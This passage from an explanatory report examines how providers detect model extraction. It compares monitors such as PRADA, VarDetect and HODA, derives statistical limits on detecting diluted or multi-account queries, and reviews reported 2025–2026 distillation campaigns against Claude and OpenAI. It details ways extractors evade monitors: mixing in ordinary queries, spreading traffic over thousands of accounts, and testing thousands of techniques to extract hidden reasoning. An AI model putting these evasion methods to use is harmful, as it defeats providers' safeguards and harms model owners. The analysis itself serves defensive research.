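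Pal and colleagues then tested VarDetect against two extractors who knew about it. One mixed extraction queries with ordinary ones. At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect raised no alarm when 5 per cent of the queries were meant to extract the clothing model. At 15 per cent, it caught every extraction except the one that used photographs to extract the road-sign model, which it flagged only when extraction queries made up 25 per cent of the total. Pal and colleagues argue that VarDetect still hinders the extractor, who has to send at least four to seven times as many queries to avoid detection.

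A weakness of VarDetect is that it keeps only the last 100 queries, so it can measure the current proportion of suspicious queries but not their total. An account that has sent 5,000 extraction queries among 100,000 looks the same as one that has sent five among 100. Sending queries more slowly makes no difference, because the monitor's window is set by number of queries, not by time.

The other informed extractor knew the autoencoder's weights and repeatedly adjusted each image to bring its code closer to normal. None of these attempts succeeded, even with up to 5,000 adjustments per image and a wide range of step sizes. This was a stricter test than most monitors of the period faced, but it covered only one method of adjustment, on handwritten digits, so a better method might still work.

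### How hard the queries are for the teacher

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues built HODA, a monitor that uses how the teacher's labels change during training. As a classifier trains, its labels for some images stop changing early, while its labels for others keep changing. The provider saves copies of the teacher at several points during training, numbers them in order, and runs every customer query through all of them. An image's hardness is the number of the earliest copy that gives it the same label as every later copy.

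Suppose there are five copies, numbered 0 to 4. If they label an image as cat, dog, dog, dog and dog, its hardness is 1, because the label stays the same from copy 1 onward. If the labels are ship, cat, dog, cat and dog, the hardness is 4. HODA can compute hardness without the image's true label. Images like those in the training data tend to be easy, while few generated images or unrelated photographs are. Hardness depends on the teacher too. Most CIFAR-10 test images are easy for the CIFAR-10 teacher but hard for the CIFAR-100 teacher.

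HODA calculates the proportion of each account's queries that fall at each level of hardness. It compares this profile with that of normal images by calculating 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two. The result ranges from 0, when the profiles rise and fall together exactly, to 2, when they are opposites. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set the threshold at the largest value they found in 40,000 random samples of normal images, so they needed no examples of extraction to choose it.

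They compared two versions of HODA, with 11 and 5 saved copies, against PRADA and VarDetect. The table shows the percentage of extractors that each monitor flagged when the teacher was the CIFAR-10 classifier. Each column covers two forms of the extraction.

| Monitor | Queries seen | Generated images (%) | Photographs from other collections (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PRADA | 100 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
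| PRADA | 500 | 96.7 and 94.2 | 4.4 and 1.6 |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100 and 100 | 0.7 and 16.6 |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100 and 100 | 73.8 and 100 |
| HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 100 and 100 | 93.8 and 93.9 |
| HODA, 11 copies | 50 | 100 and 100 | 99.9 and 99.7 |
| HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to VarDetect, because Pal and colleagues gave no automatic rule for setting its threshold, so Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used one of their own. HODA's results also held for teachers that recognised bird species and a broad range of everyday objects. For both, the version with 11 copies caught every photograph sender after 100 queries.

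HODA's false-positive rate in these tests was about 0.02 per cent, or two in 10,000 simulated customers. Those customers were not independent, because they all drew their images at random from the same 60 per cent of the teacher's test set, which for CIFAR-10 is 6,000 images. Khilar's objection to counting 960 samples from 24 weeks also applies here. The test images came from the same collection as the training data, so they probably matched it more closely than a real customer's photographs would. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also simulated customers with images from another collection that shared the teacher's categories, but described the results only as decent.

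Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also tested HODA against an informed extractor who had 1,000 normal images and used them to disguise the extraction. HODA detected this extractor better with longer query histories. Even when 90 per cent of the queries were normal, it could catch most kinds of extraction at a high rate if it saw enough queries, up to the experiment's limit of 4,000. The exception was extraction that sent photographs to the CIFAR-10 teacher. The researchers expected a longer history to help there too, but did not have enough data to check. Making nine in ten queries normal also makes the extraction take ten times as long. They argued that an extractor with no normal images would find it hard to evade HODA, but did not test this.

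HODA can track long query histories because it stores only 11 numbers per account, or five in the smaller version, however many queries the customer sends. In a comparison of the two, PRADA stored an average of 471 images per user over 500 queries. However, HODA's provider has to run every query through five or 11 models, which takes extra computing but is tolerable for a small image classifier.

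All of this assumes that the extractor uses one account. HODA identifies each customer by an email address or phone number and keeps a separate profile for each. VarDetect also treats each account as one user, so both are weak against an extractor who spreads queries across many accounts.

### What a group of customers has learned

An earlier monitor, described in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017), did combine accounts. It estimated how much of the teacher a customer, or a group of customers, could rebuild from the answers they had received, rather than looking for strange queries.

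The teachers were decision trees. A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests, such as whether a borrower's income exceeds a certain amount, until it reaches a leaf, the end point that gives the prediction. The monitor trains its own tree on a customer's queries and the teacher's answers, then checks how well this tree sorts a validation set, a group of examples that the teacher's owner supplied.

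The check uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share pᵢ of the group belongs to class i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With logarithms to base 2, a group of 100 borrowers has an entropy of 1 if half of them will repay. Suppose the customer's tree divides them into two groups of 50, one with 40 who will repay and the other with 10. Each group has an entropy of about 0.72, so the tree has reduced the entropy by about 0.28. If the teacher separates the borrowers perfectly, it reduces the entropy by 1. The customer's extraction status is the ratio of the tree's reduction to the teacher's, here about 28 per cent, and the monitor warns the owner when this status passes a chosen level.

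Training a new tree for every customer is slow, so Kesarwani and colleagues also devised a faster estimate. For every leaf of the teacher, the monitor records the lowest and highest values the customer has tried for each feature, which define a box. If a leaf covers a range of ages and incomes, and the customer's queries span half of each range, the box covers a quarter of the leaf. The monitor compares the total volume of the boxes in each class with the volume of that class in the teacher, and weights the results by how common the classes are. This estimate works only for continuous features.

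The monitor can also apply both estimates to a group of customers by pooling their queries and calculating a joint status. Checking every possible group would be impractical, because 10,000 customers form about 8 × 10¹⁷ groups of five. The monitor instead starts with the customer who has learned most, then repeatedly adds whoever increases the group's knowledge most. Finding a group of five this way takes about 50,000 calculations.

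Kesarwani and colleagues simulated ten extractors attacking the same teacher model. In one example, after each had sent 1,000 queries, the extraction status was 28 per cent for a single extractor, 51 per cent for three colluding and 69 per cent for five. A monitor that tracked each account separately would have underestimated the extraction status of the five colluding extractors by more than half.

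But all ten of Kesarwani and colleagues' simulated customers were extractors, so the simulation did not measure how high an honest group would score. Any five honest customers who use a model heavily will also know a good deal about it between them, even if they have never met. Juuti and colleagues raise a similar objection about single customers, who may have legitimate reasons to explore much of the input space. A high joint status shows that the provider has given out enough answers to rebuild much of the model, but not that one person has collected them.

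Kesarwani and colleagues did not test their monitor against an extractor who knew about it. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which proposes its own extraction method, suggests that such an extractor could choose less informative queries and cover less of the input space. By the monitor's measure, though, that extractor would also learn less. This is an advantage over PRADA, which an extractor can evade by adding useless queries without learning any less. The advantage holds only if the monitor measures what the extractor wants to learn, and learning is much easier to measure for a decision tree than for a large neural network. Pal and colleagues say that the monitoring method cannot extend to neural networks, whereas *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* credits Kesarwani and colleagues with having demonstrated it on one.

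Dziedzic and colleagues proposed calibrated proof of work in 2022 as a gentler response to revealing queries. A customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer, and the puzzles take more computing as the customer's queries reveal more about the model. The provider never has to decide whether a customer is extracting the model. An honest customer with unusual queries waits longer but keeps the account, and an extractor can continue by using more computing. Spreading queries across accounts could weaken this defence too, if the provider tracks each account separately and every new account starts with easy puzzles.

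### Four hundred accounts

*FDINet* (2023) returned to the problem of collusion. It compares the features that a teacher computes from a customer's queries with those from the teacher's training data, and looks for accounts whose queries deviate in similar ways. Most monitors still treated each account separately, and *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can fail badly.

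PRADA was tested on a digit classifier against an extractor with 2,500 queries. When one account sent them all, PRADA flagged 46.2 per cent of the extraction queries and raised no false alarms. When 400 accounts took turns, it flagged none, because each account sent only six or seven queries and the tested version needed 50 before running its test. The original needs more than 100 distances between queries, so it would have done no better.

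PRADA flagged none of the extraction queries because its test never ran, not because they looked harmless. Schwarzer and colleagues confirmed this by running PRADA on the queries from all 400 accounts as though they came from one customer. It then flagged 83.1 per cent of the extraction queries, again without false alarms.

Pooling stopped working once the extractor mixed in ordinary queries, which made up 99 per cent of the traffic. PRADA flagged 99.3 per cent of the extraction queries, but only about 1 per cent of its alarms were correct. A monitor that flagged every query would have scored almost the same. Disguising 2,500 useful queries this way requires about 250,000 queries in all, or 625 per account.

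The scoring behind this last result counts an alarm on an ordinary query as false. In the algorithm that Schwarzer and colleagues describe, however, the extractor's own accounts also send the ordinary queries, so such an alarm still points to a guilty account. A provider that wanted only to find the accounts might find these alarms useful. But on a real service the pool would also include honest customers' queries, and an alarm about the pool does not identify whose queries caused it. The experiment also covers only one simple teacher, one monitor and one way of generating queries. Its threshold for PRADA was lower than the one Juuti and colleagues had used for digits, which makes PRADA slower to raise an alarm.

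Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that monitors should rely less on the statistical pattern of queries and more on what queries from all accounts together reveal about the model. Kesarwani and colleagues had measured something close to this for decision trees nine years earlier. Doing the same for a language model would require estimating what a student model learns from thousands of text answers and distinguishing one extractor's accounts from those of thousands of unrelated customers.

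## What slow or spread-out extraction does to the evidence

PRADA missed the extraction that Schwarzer and colleagues spread over 400 accounts because no account sent enough queries for PRADA to run its test. A monitor that required no minimum number of queries would still have had little evidence. The evidence any monitor can get from one account's queries is limited, and that limit falls sharply as the extractor mixes in more ordinary traffic.

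### The evidence in one account's queries

Suppose normal customers' queries follow a distribution P, while extraction queries follow a different distribution, Q. An attacker's account sends n queries, drawing a fraction e of them from Q and the rest from P. The monitor has to distinguish this mixture from queries drawn only from P.

The best possible monitor would calculate, for each query, how much likelier it is under the mixture than under P. It would take the natural logarithm of each ratio and add them up. The total is the evidence against the account, in units called nats. One nat multiplies the odds of guilt by about 2.7. For a guilty account, the expected evidence is at most

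n × e² × χ²(Q‖P), where χ²(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x)²/P(x) − 1

and the sum runs over every possible query x. The last factor is the chi-squared divergence of Q from P. It is 0 when extraction queries are distributed exactly like normal ones, and it grows as the extractor favours queries that normal customers rarely send.

Let L = Q(x)/P(x), so that the ratio for a single query is 1 + e(L − 1). Because ln(1 + y) is never more than y, the query adds at most e(L − 1) to the evidence. L − 1 averages 0 over normal queries and χ² over extraction queries. Only a fraction e of the account's queries are extraction queries, so the average contribution is at most e²χ². The fraction is squared because dilution has two effects. The account contains fewer extraction queries, and each one is weaker evidence because the monitor is looking for a fainter pattern. The course notes *f-Divergence* give a more general version,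 in which most measures of the difference between two distributions behave like the chi-squared divergence when a little of one is mixed into the other.

For example, suppose that one in 11 normal queries asks for step-by-step reasoning, every extraction query does, and the two kinds are otherwise alike. Then χ² is 10. The table shows what the monitor would record in 1,000 queries.

| | Innocent account | 1% extraction | 5% extraction |
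|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected requests for reasoning | 91 | 100 | 136 |
| Excess, in standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Upper bound on expected evidence | – | 1 nat | 25 nats |
| Actual expected evidence | – | 0.5 nats | 11 nats |
| Power at a 0.1% false-positive rate | – | Under 2% | About 93% |

Cutting the extraction queries from 50 to 10 in every 1,000 divides the bound by 25, and the monitor would almost certainly miss an account that it would very probably have caught at the higher rate.

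A rule called the data-processing inequality turns the bound on evidence into a bound on power. It says that no calculation performed on the queries can make two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. A monitor boils a whole query history down to a yes or a no, so if it flags guilty accounts with probability b and innocent ones with probability a, then

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ expected evidence

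With a = 0.001 and b = 0.22, the left side is 0.99, so one nat limits any monitor's power to about 22 per cent. This limit is loose, since applying the same inequality to the chi-squared divergence of the whole history lowers it to about 4 per cent, and the best monitor in the example has even less power. With 25 nats the inequality sets no limit, because perfect power requires only 6.9 nats.

### How much one account can hide

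The same mathematics applies to sending a radio signal that an eavesdropper cannot detect. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) uses the fact that expected evidence adds up over independent observations, so keeping the total small limits how well any test can detect the signal. Wang, Wornell and Zheng showed in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) that, for a wide class of channels, the amount of information a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the transmission's length.

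Extraction through a single account follows the same square-root rule. To hold the bound at 1 nat when the divergence is 10, an extractor can include √(n/10) extraction queries among n, which is 10 in 1,000 or 100 in 100,000. Collecting the 1,000 reasoning traces that were enough to train the second s1 model would take 10 million queries. Hiding extraction queries among ordinary ones in one account therefore takes far more queries than it did against VarDetect, which kept only the last 100.

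Slow extraction helps the attacker only if the monitor discards earlier evidence, because time does not appear in the formula. If the monitor starts afresh each day and the account sends 100 queries a day, the 25 nats of evidence against the 5 per cent extractor are split into 2.5 nats a day, which is too little to be convincing on any single day.

Wang and colleagues' result holds only if the sender cannot combine other signals to imitate silence exactly. The equivalent for an extractor would be a set of useful queries that together have the same distribution as normal use. The divergence would then be zero, and the extractor could send as many as they like. This is realistic for language models, because ordinary questions can elicit the answers a student model needs. *MISLEADER* (2025) argues that most defences do not yet deal with extractors whose queries resemble normal ones, and proposes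 instead to change the model that answers them.

### Where the bound does not apply

Careless extractors are easier to catch than the formula suggests, because the bound fails when they send a query that no normal user would ever send. If P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not, the divergence is infinite, and one such query is enough to identify the account as an extractor's. Very rare queries have a weaker form of the same effect. Suppose an odd phrase left over from the extractor's software appears in 1 per cent of extraction queries but only one in a million normal ones. Even if only 1 per cent of an extractor's queries are for extraction, about one extracting account in ten would send the phrase at least once in 1,000 queries, compared with one normal account in a thousand. This is far better than the result from counting requests for reasoning.

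The bound also assumes that the queries are independent. PRADA worked because each generated image lay a fixed distance from an earlier one, so the queries were not independent. Prompts written from a template are also related, and a monitor that compares them can find evidence that the bound leaves out.

Other assumptions favour the monitor. The bound applies even to a provider that knows P and Q exactly, but a real provider has to estimate what normal queries look like and guess what extractors send. The bound also treats all normal customers as alike. A mathematics tutor might ask for reasoning in 15 per cent of queries and so look more suspicious than the extractor in the table, which asks for it in 5 per cent. To avoid flagging tutors, the provider would have to raise its threshold and lose some of the power calculated above.

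*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues) derives similar upper bounds for monitors that look for a different attack, in which someone sends many near-identical queries to find an input that fools the model. There too, beyond a certain point, a provider can detect more attacks only by accepting more false alarms.

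### A million customers

Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's million accounts are guilty, and that extraction queries make up 1 per cent of each guilty account's queries. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the monitor flags 999 of the 999,000 innocent accounts. If its power reaches the 22 per cent cap, it also flags 220 guilty ones, so about four in five flagged accounts are innocent. The best monitor in the example has much less power and would flag fewer than 20 guilty accounts, along with about 1,000 innocent ones.

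Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits such systems. The same calculation in nats starts with odds of 1 to 999 that a given account is guilty, before the provider looks at any queries. One nat of evidence improves those odds only to about 1 to 368. The provider needs 6.9 nats to reach even odds, and considerably more before it would want to ban a paying customer.

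### Linking the accounts

Evidence adds up across accounts as well as queries. If the provider knows that 25 accounts belong together, and 1 per cent of the queries in each are extraction queries, it has up to 25 nats of evidence against the group. That is as much as it would have against a single account at 5 per cent.

An extractor who wants 100,000 answers at this dilution needs 10,000 such accounts, which send 10 million queries between them. That much traffic would normally include about 909,000 requests for reasoning, with a standard deviation of 909. The group sends about 91,000 more, an excess of 100 standard deviations, which is obvious once the provider links the accounts. The extractor is therefore safe only if the provider doesn't know which accounts belong together. Schwarzer and colleagues call the belief that an extraction comes from one identity the single-client assumption.

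The links have to be fairly accurate, because innocent accounts in the group dilute the evidence again. If the provider pools 25 guilty accounts with 2,475 innocent ones, the excess shrinks from five standard deviations to half of one. Searching for colluding customers, as Kesarwani and colleagues do, also produces false positives, because some of the many possible groups will look guilty by chance. The provider therefore needs stronger evidence against a group it found by searching than against one linked by, say, a shared payment card.

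The provider could instead pool the traffic from all accounts. If 10,000 extracting accounts are hidden among a million, the total traffic is a billion queries and the excess is still 10 standard deviations. The excess depends only on how many extraction queries there are, not on how many accounts send them, so spreading them out would not help the extractor if the provider knew the normal number of requests for reasoning exactly. But the excess is only 0.1 per cent of all such requests. To notice it, the provider would have to know the normal number to within a fraction of that, and real traffic changes by far more when students have homework due. Pooling also doesn't show the provider which accounts to ban.

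### Many weak signals with no known links

A defender can also look at how the accounts' scores are distributed, which falls between judging each account alone and adding up all the traffic. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops such a method for problems where a few of many measurements are slightly abnormal and nobody knows which. One of its examples is covert radio traffic that uses a few frequencies at a time and keeps changing them. An extractor with many accounts presents much the same problem.

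The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students a story about a young psychologist. The psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5 per cent level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism applies this check to a whole collection of tests. The provider gives each of its N accounts a p-value, and at each level α compares the share of accounts with p-values below α with the share that chance would produce, which is α itself:

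HC = max over α of √N × (share below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

The fraction measures the surplus in standard deviations. The provider takes the largest value over a range of levels, so it doesn't have to know in advance how many accounts are guilty or how suspicious each one looks.

Suppose that 1,000 accounts in a million are guilty, and that 2 per cent of each guilty account's queries are for extraction. In the reasoning example, this raises a guilty account's score by two standard deviations, but scores that high are common enough among innocent accounts. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the million accounts to 1 per cent, the provider would have to set its threshold at 5.6 standard deviations. It would then have about one chance in seven of catching even one guilty account. The total traffic would show an excess of two standard deviations, which is hardly conclusive.

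Higher criticism does better. At the 0.1 per cent level, the provider expects to flag 1,000 accounts by chance and finds about 1,137, a surplus of 4.3 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin show that when no one is guilty, the statistic is close to √(2 ln ln N) for large N, or about 2.3 for a million accounts. The provider can therefore be fairly sure that an extraction is under way, although 999 of the 1,137 flagged accounts are innocent and it cannot tell which. It can narrow the list by raising the threshold to four standard deviations, which would flag about 54 accounts, 23 of them guilty. Donoho and Jin found that for weak signals the best threshold is about twice the typical guilty score, because the number of innocent accounts falls faster than the number of guilty ones as the score rises.

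They also worked out when detection is possible. Suppose N^(1−β) of N accounts belong to an extractor, and each of those accounts has its score raised by √(2r ln N). For β between ½ and ¾, extraction can be detected when r is greater than β − ½, and no test works when r is smaller. For β between ¾ and 1, r has to exceed (1 − √(1 − β))², and looking at the highest score works as well as higher criticism. In a population of a million accounts, this second range covers extractors with about 30 accounts or fewer.

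These boundaries hold in the limit as N grows, and they make detection look easier than it would be for a real service. For 100 guilty accounts in a million, the formula puts the boundary at a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations. But at that shift the provider would find only about 17 extra accounts at the 0.1 per cent level, where the number that appear by chance has a standard deviation of about 32. A campaign with 100 accounts would have to be much less careful than the formula implies before higher criticism could detect it.

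*The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (2021) points out that when there are many effects, each too weak for higher criticism, a test that adds them up can be much more powerful. An extractor who sent one extraction query in every 1,000 from each of 100,000 accounts would create this situation, and the provider would again have to examine the total across accounts.

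In practice, calibration is likely to be the main obstacle. The surplus of 137 accounts is evidence of extraction only if the provider knows that its false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were 0.114 per cent, the same surplus would appear with no extraction at all. Khilar's 24 weeks of innocent traffic are not nearly enough to estimate the rate that precisely. Innocent accounts also change their behaviour together, as when a new class of students signs up, and this produces surpluses that would be extremely unlikely if accounts were independent. A provider could compare this week's surplus with those of earlier weeks, but Khilar's slowly growing campaign would then become part of the baseline.

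### Queries that no efficient monitor can recognise

Linking accounts defeats an extractor whose queries differ from normal ones, but it does not help when the queries look normal no matter how many the provider collects. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for some models an extractor can produce queries that look normal to every monitor that runs in a reasonable amount of time.

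The theorem covers what Karchmer calls observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and stops them from reconstructing the model. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, since a defence can admit everybody or shut everybody out.

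For some models, a monitor could in principle serve honest clients and still stop extractors. Suppose a model is hard to learn from randomly chosen examples, so an extractor has to choose its queries cleverly. If the monitor admits only clients whose queries look randomly chosen, honest clients who query that way get their answers and extractors learn nothing useful. Karchmer shows that this argument gives provable security and that it captures the reasoning behind earlier monitors. The argument fails if an extractor can choose queries cleverly and still make them look random.

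*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed how to learn a function from queries without teaching it to someone who sees the queries and answers. Its example is a biologist, Alice, who wants to run experiments in a laboratory open to the public without onlookers learning from them. A covert learning algorithm has to produce a good copy of the function it queries. There must also be a simulator, an efficient program with access only to random examples, whose output no efficient observer can tell from the learner's real queries and answers. An efficient observer who watches the real queries therefore gains nothing that random examples would not have provided.

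Their method relies on a problem called learning parity with noise, in which the goal is to find a secret string of bits from examples. Each example is a random string of the same length, with an extra bit that is 1 if the two strings share 1s at an odd number of positions and 0 otherwise. If the secret is 1011 and the random string is 1101, they share 1s at two positions, the first and last, so the extra bit is 0. With enough examples, anyone can find the secret by solving linear equations. But if some of the extra bits are wrong at random, the equations contradict one another and the problem appears to become extremely hard. The fastest known algorithm takes about 2^(n/log n) steps for a secret of n bits, according to *Privacy*, lecture notes from a course at MIT (Ozer and Yun, 2026).

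The same problem is easy for someone who can choose the strings. Ozer and Yun describe a method that needs only slightly more than n queries and works by comparing the answers to strings that differ in a single bit. A monitor would spot those pairs at once. Canetti and Karchmer's learner hides each useful query under a mask made from noisy parities, so the queries look like random strings to anyone without the secrets behind the masks. The learner knows those secrets, so it can work out from the answers what the useful queries would have shown.

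The masked queries only look random, and a monitor with unlimited computing time could discover this. The query history contains the evidence, perhaps a lot of it, but finding it would require solving the noisy parity problem. Dilution protects the attacker differently, by leaving little evidence to find.

Canetti and Karchmer constructed a covert learner for decision trees of polynomial size, meaning trees whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. They assumed that noisy parity stays hard even for algorithms that run for somewhat more than 2^√n steps. Under a similar assumption, Karchmer proved that no efficient monitor for such trees can be both complete, in a basic sense, and sound. A complete monitor has to admit honest clients, and an efficient one cannot distinguish the covert learner from them, so it also admits the covert learner, which then reconstructs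 the tree. The extractor does not need to know how the monitor works or adapt its queries to earlier answers.

This settles the question in principle for decision trees, even for monitors that have not been invented yet. It also holds when the provider pools the queries, because they still look random together.

### The reach of the theorem

The honest clients in this theory are unlike most real customers. Canetti and Karchmer's queries imitate uniformly random inputs, in which a coin toss decides each yes-or-no feature. When a bank uses a decision tree to assess borrowers, real queries describe plausible people, whose incomes are related to their ages and jobs. A monitor that rejected implausible borrowers would block the covert learner without blocking many honest customers. Karchmer extended the method to distributions in which each feature has its own probability, but the features must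 still be independent. The extension also covers only functions that depend on a logarithmic number of variables, or roughly ten for a model with 1,000 features.

The theorem does not cover neural networks, so it leaves open whether monitors can protect them. No such theorem could cover all neural networks. Ozer and Yun explain that a fairly shallow network can compute a pseudorandom function, whose answers no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. Nobody can efficiently extract such a network through queries, so it needs no monitor. The networks that people want to copy differ in having regular patterns that another model can learn.

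Extractors may not need cryptography for those networks. Covert learning matters only when random examples are not enough to learn the model; otherwise, an extractor can send ordinary queries and keep the answers. The photographs that PRADA failed to flag and the mathematics questions behind s1 are closer to this second case than to masked parities. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning against promises of guaranteed detection than as a description of what extractors do.

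The covert learner may also be too expensive to use. It needs a polynomial number of queries, which counts as efficient in theory but can be enormous. In Canetti and Karchmer's proof, a quantity that governs the number of queries grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of features times the square of the tree's size. For a tree with 50 features and 100 leaves, that product is about 60 billion, before allowing for constants or the accuracy required. At Tramèr and colleagues' price of $0.50 per thousand queries, that many would cost more than $30 million, and the model is hardly worth that much. The proof only shows that this many queries are enough, so a later method might need far fewer. But a provider can defeat an extraction that the theorem allows by limiting each customer's queries or charging more for heavy use.

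The provider can also alter its answers, a case Canetti and Karchmer considered. In a second version of covert learning, an observer can read and alter the answers, and the learner either ends up with a good copy or notices the tampering and stops. The basic form of this version gives the learner some correct examples that the observer has not touched, which an extractor may not have if all its answers come from the provider.

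The theorem concerns only what the provider can infer from the queries themselves. Masking a query does not hide who paid for it, so if 10,000 accounts pay with the same few cards, the provider can link them without solving any parity problem.

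## The distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In practice, providers link accounts through payment and network data. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large extraction campaigns in 2026, and both used this data alongside evidence from the queries. Nearly all the published figures come from these two companies, which could lose business to copies of their models and can count only the campaigns they detect.

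### Three companies and 24,000 accounts

The dispute goes back to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in early 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting the OpenAI API to reveal reasoning that it normally hides, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts. Google had been showing customers Gemini's reasoning and soon began to hide it, probably because it feared distillation. OpenAI later told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security.

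In February 2026 Anthropic published figures for three campaigns against Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges (a query and its answer) to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each. Anthropic did not give the campaigns' dates, so outsiders cannot work out how frequently each account sent queries.

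DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its prompts illustrate how hard it is to identify distillation from a single query. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, and a teacher might send a similar request. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek used the grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from its scores. In other prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to suggest censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because such prompts were repeated and focused on a few skills that are valuable for training.

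Anthropic needed other evidence to name the companies. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and network infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Honest customers also rush to try new models, so such a shift is weak evidence unless the accounts already look connected.

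### The campaigns of summer 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before it answered. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts. Anthropic claims that the transcripts helped to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. CyberScoop had reported an earlier Anthropic count for Alibaba's campaign of 28.8 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts over six weeks.

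Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as the work of their own models. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, and both companies built software to extract Claude's reasoning for training. DeepSeek picked out customers using coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi saved customers' conversations with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to attract such conversations. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, captured Claude's reasoning and then had Claude clean it up for training.

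The table shows the reported volumes divided by the number of accounts and days. The Zhipu row is based on the assumption that both of its figures cover the same ten days.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Alibaba, earlier count | Six weeks | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 27 | CyberScoop |
| Alibaba, busiest day | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to 860 | Anthropic |
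| Zhipu, cleaning of reasoning | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 282 | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 | Anthropic |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July spike | Two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 | Tom's Hardware |

*Inference-Layer Security* assumed that an ordinary heavy user sends about 125 requests a day. The average account sent fewer than that in four of these six rows, so a limit on each account's volume would have caught little of that traffic. The averages do hide some busier accounts. Fewer accounts were also active at once than the totals suggest, because providers ban accounts and extractors replace them.

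These extractors sent few queries from each account but made no effort to keep the total small. Someone who wanted only the 59,000 queries behind s1 could send about 12 from each of 5,000 accounts. The smallest campaigns in the companies' reports are DeepSeek's, with 150,000 exchanges, and one that sent OpenAI 16,000 requests in a conspicuous two-day burst. Smaller and slower campaigns may be rare, or the providers may not be detecting them, and it is impossible to tell which from a list of detected campaigns.

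### What the queries revealed

Some campaigns were easy to recognise from the text of their queries. Ordinary customers almost never send Alibaba's fixed instruction, so mixing in other queries would do little to hide it. However, an extractor can reword such an instruction once the bans begin.

OpenAI also used the text to find more accounts. Its investigators began with the 4,000 users behind the July spike and found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. This is the clearest published example of similar queries linking accounts. The accuracy of the links is less clear, since OpenAI could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one actor and attributed only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot.

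Extractors also reveal themselves when they test a provider's defences. In September, Anthropic reported that one company had sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Each failed attempt added to the company's query history, but a single success could make the testing worthwhile.

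The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed were much harder to recognise, because real customers had written them for their own purposes. Each one should look like ordinary use, and statistics about their content would barely help a monitor detect them. Anthropic has not explained how it found them, but it does use metadata and irregular activity to identify resellers' accounts, and the relayed traffic came through such accounts.

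By hiding a model's reasoning, a provider can force an extractor to send more suspicious queries than it would need for the answers alone. Ordinary questions returned only answers, so Moonshot and DeepSeek, which also wanted the reasoning behind them, had to send further requests. Those requests had an unusual purpose that a classifier could learn to recognise.

### Who is behind an account

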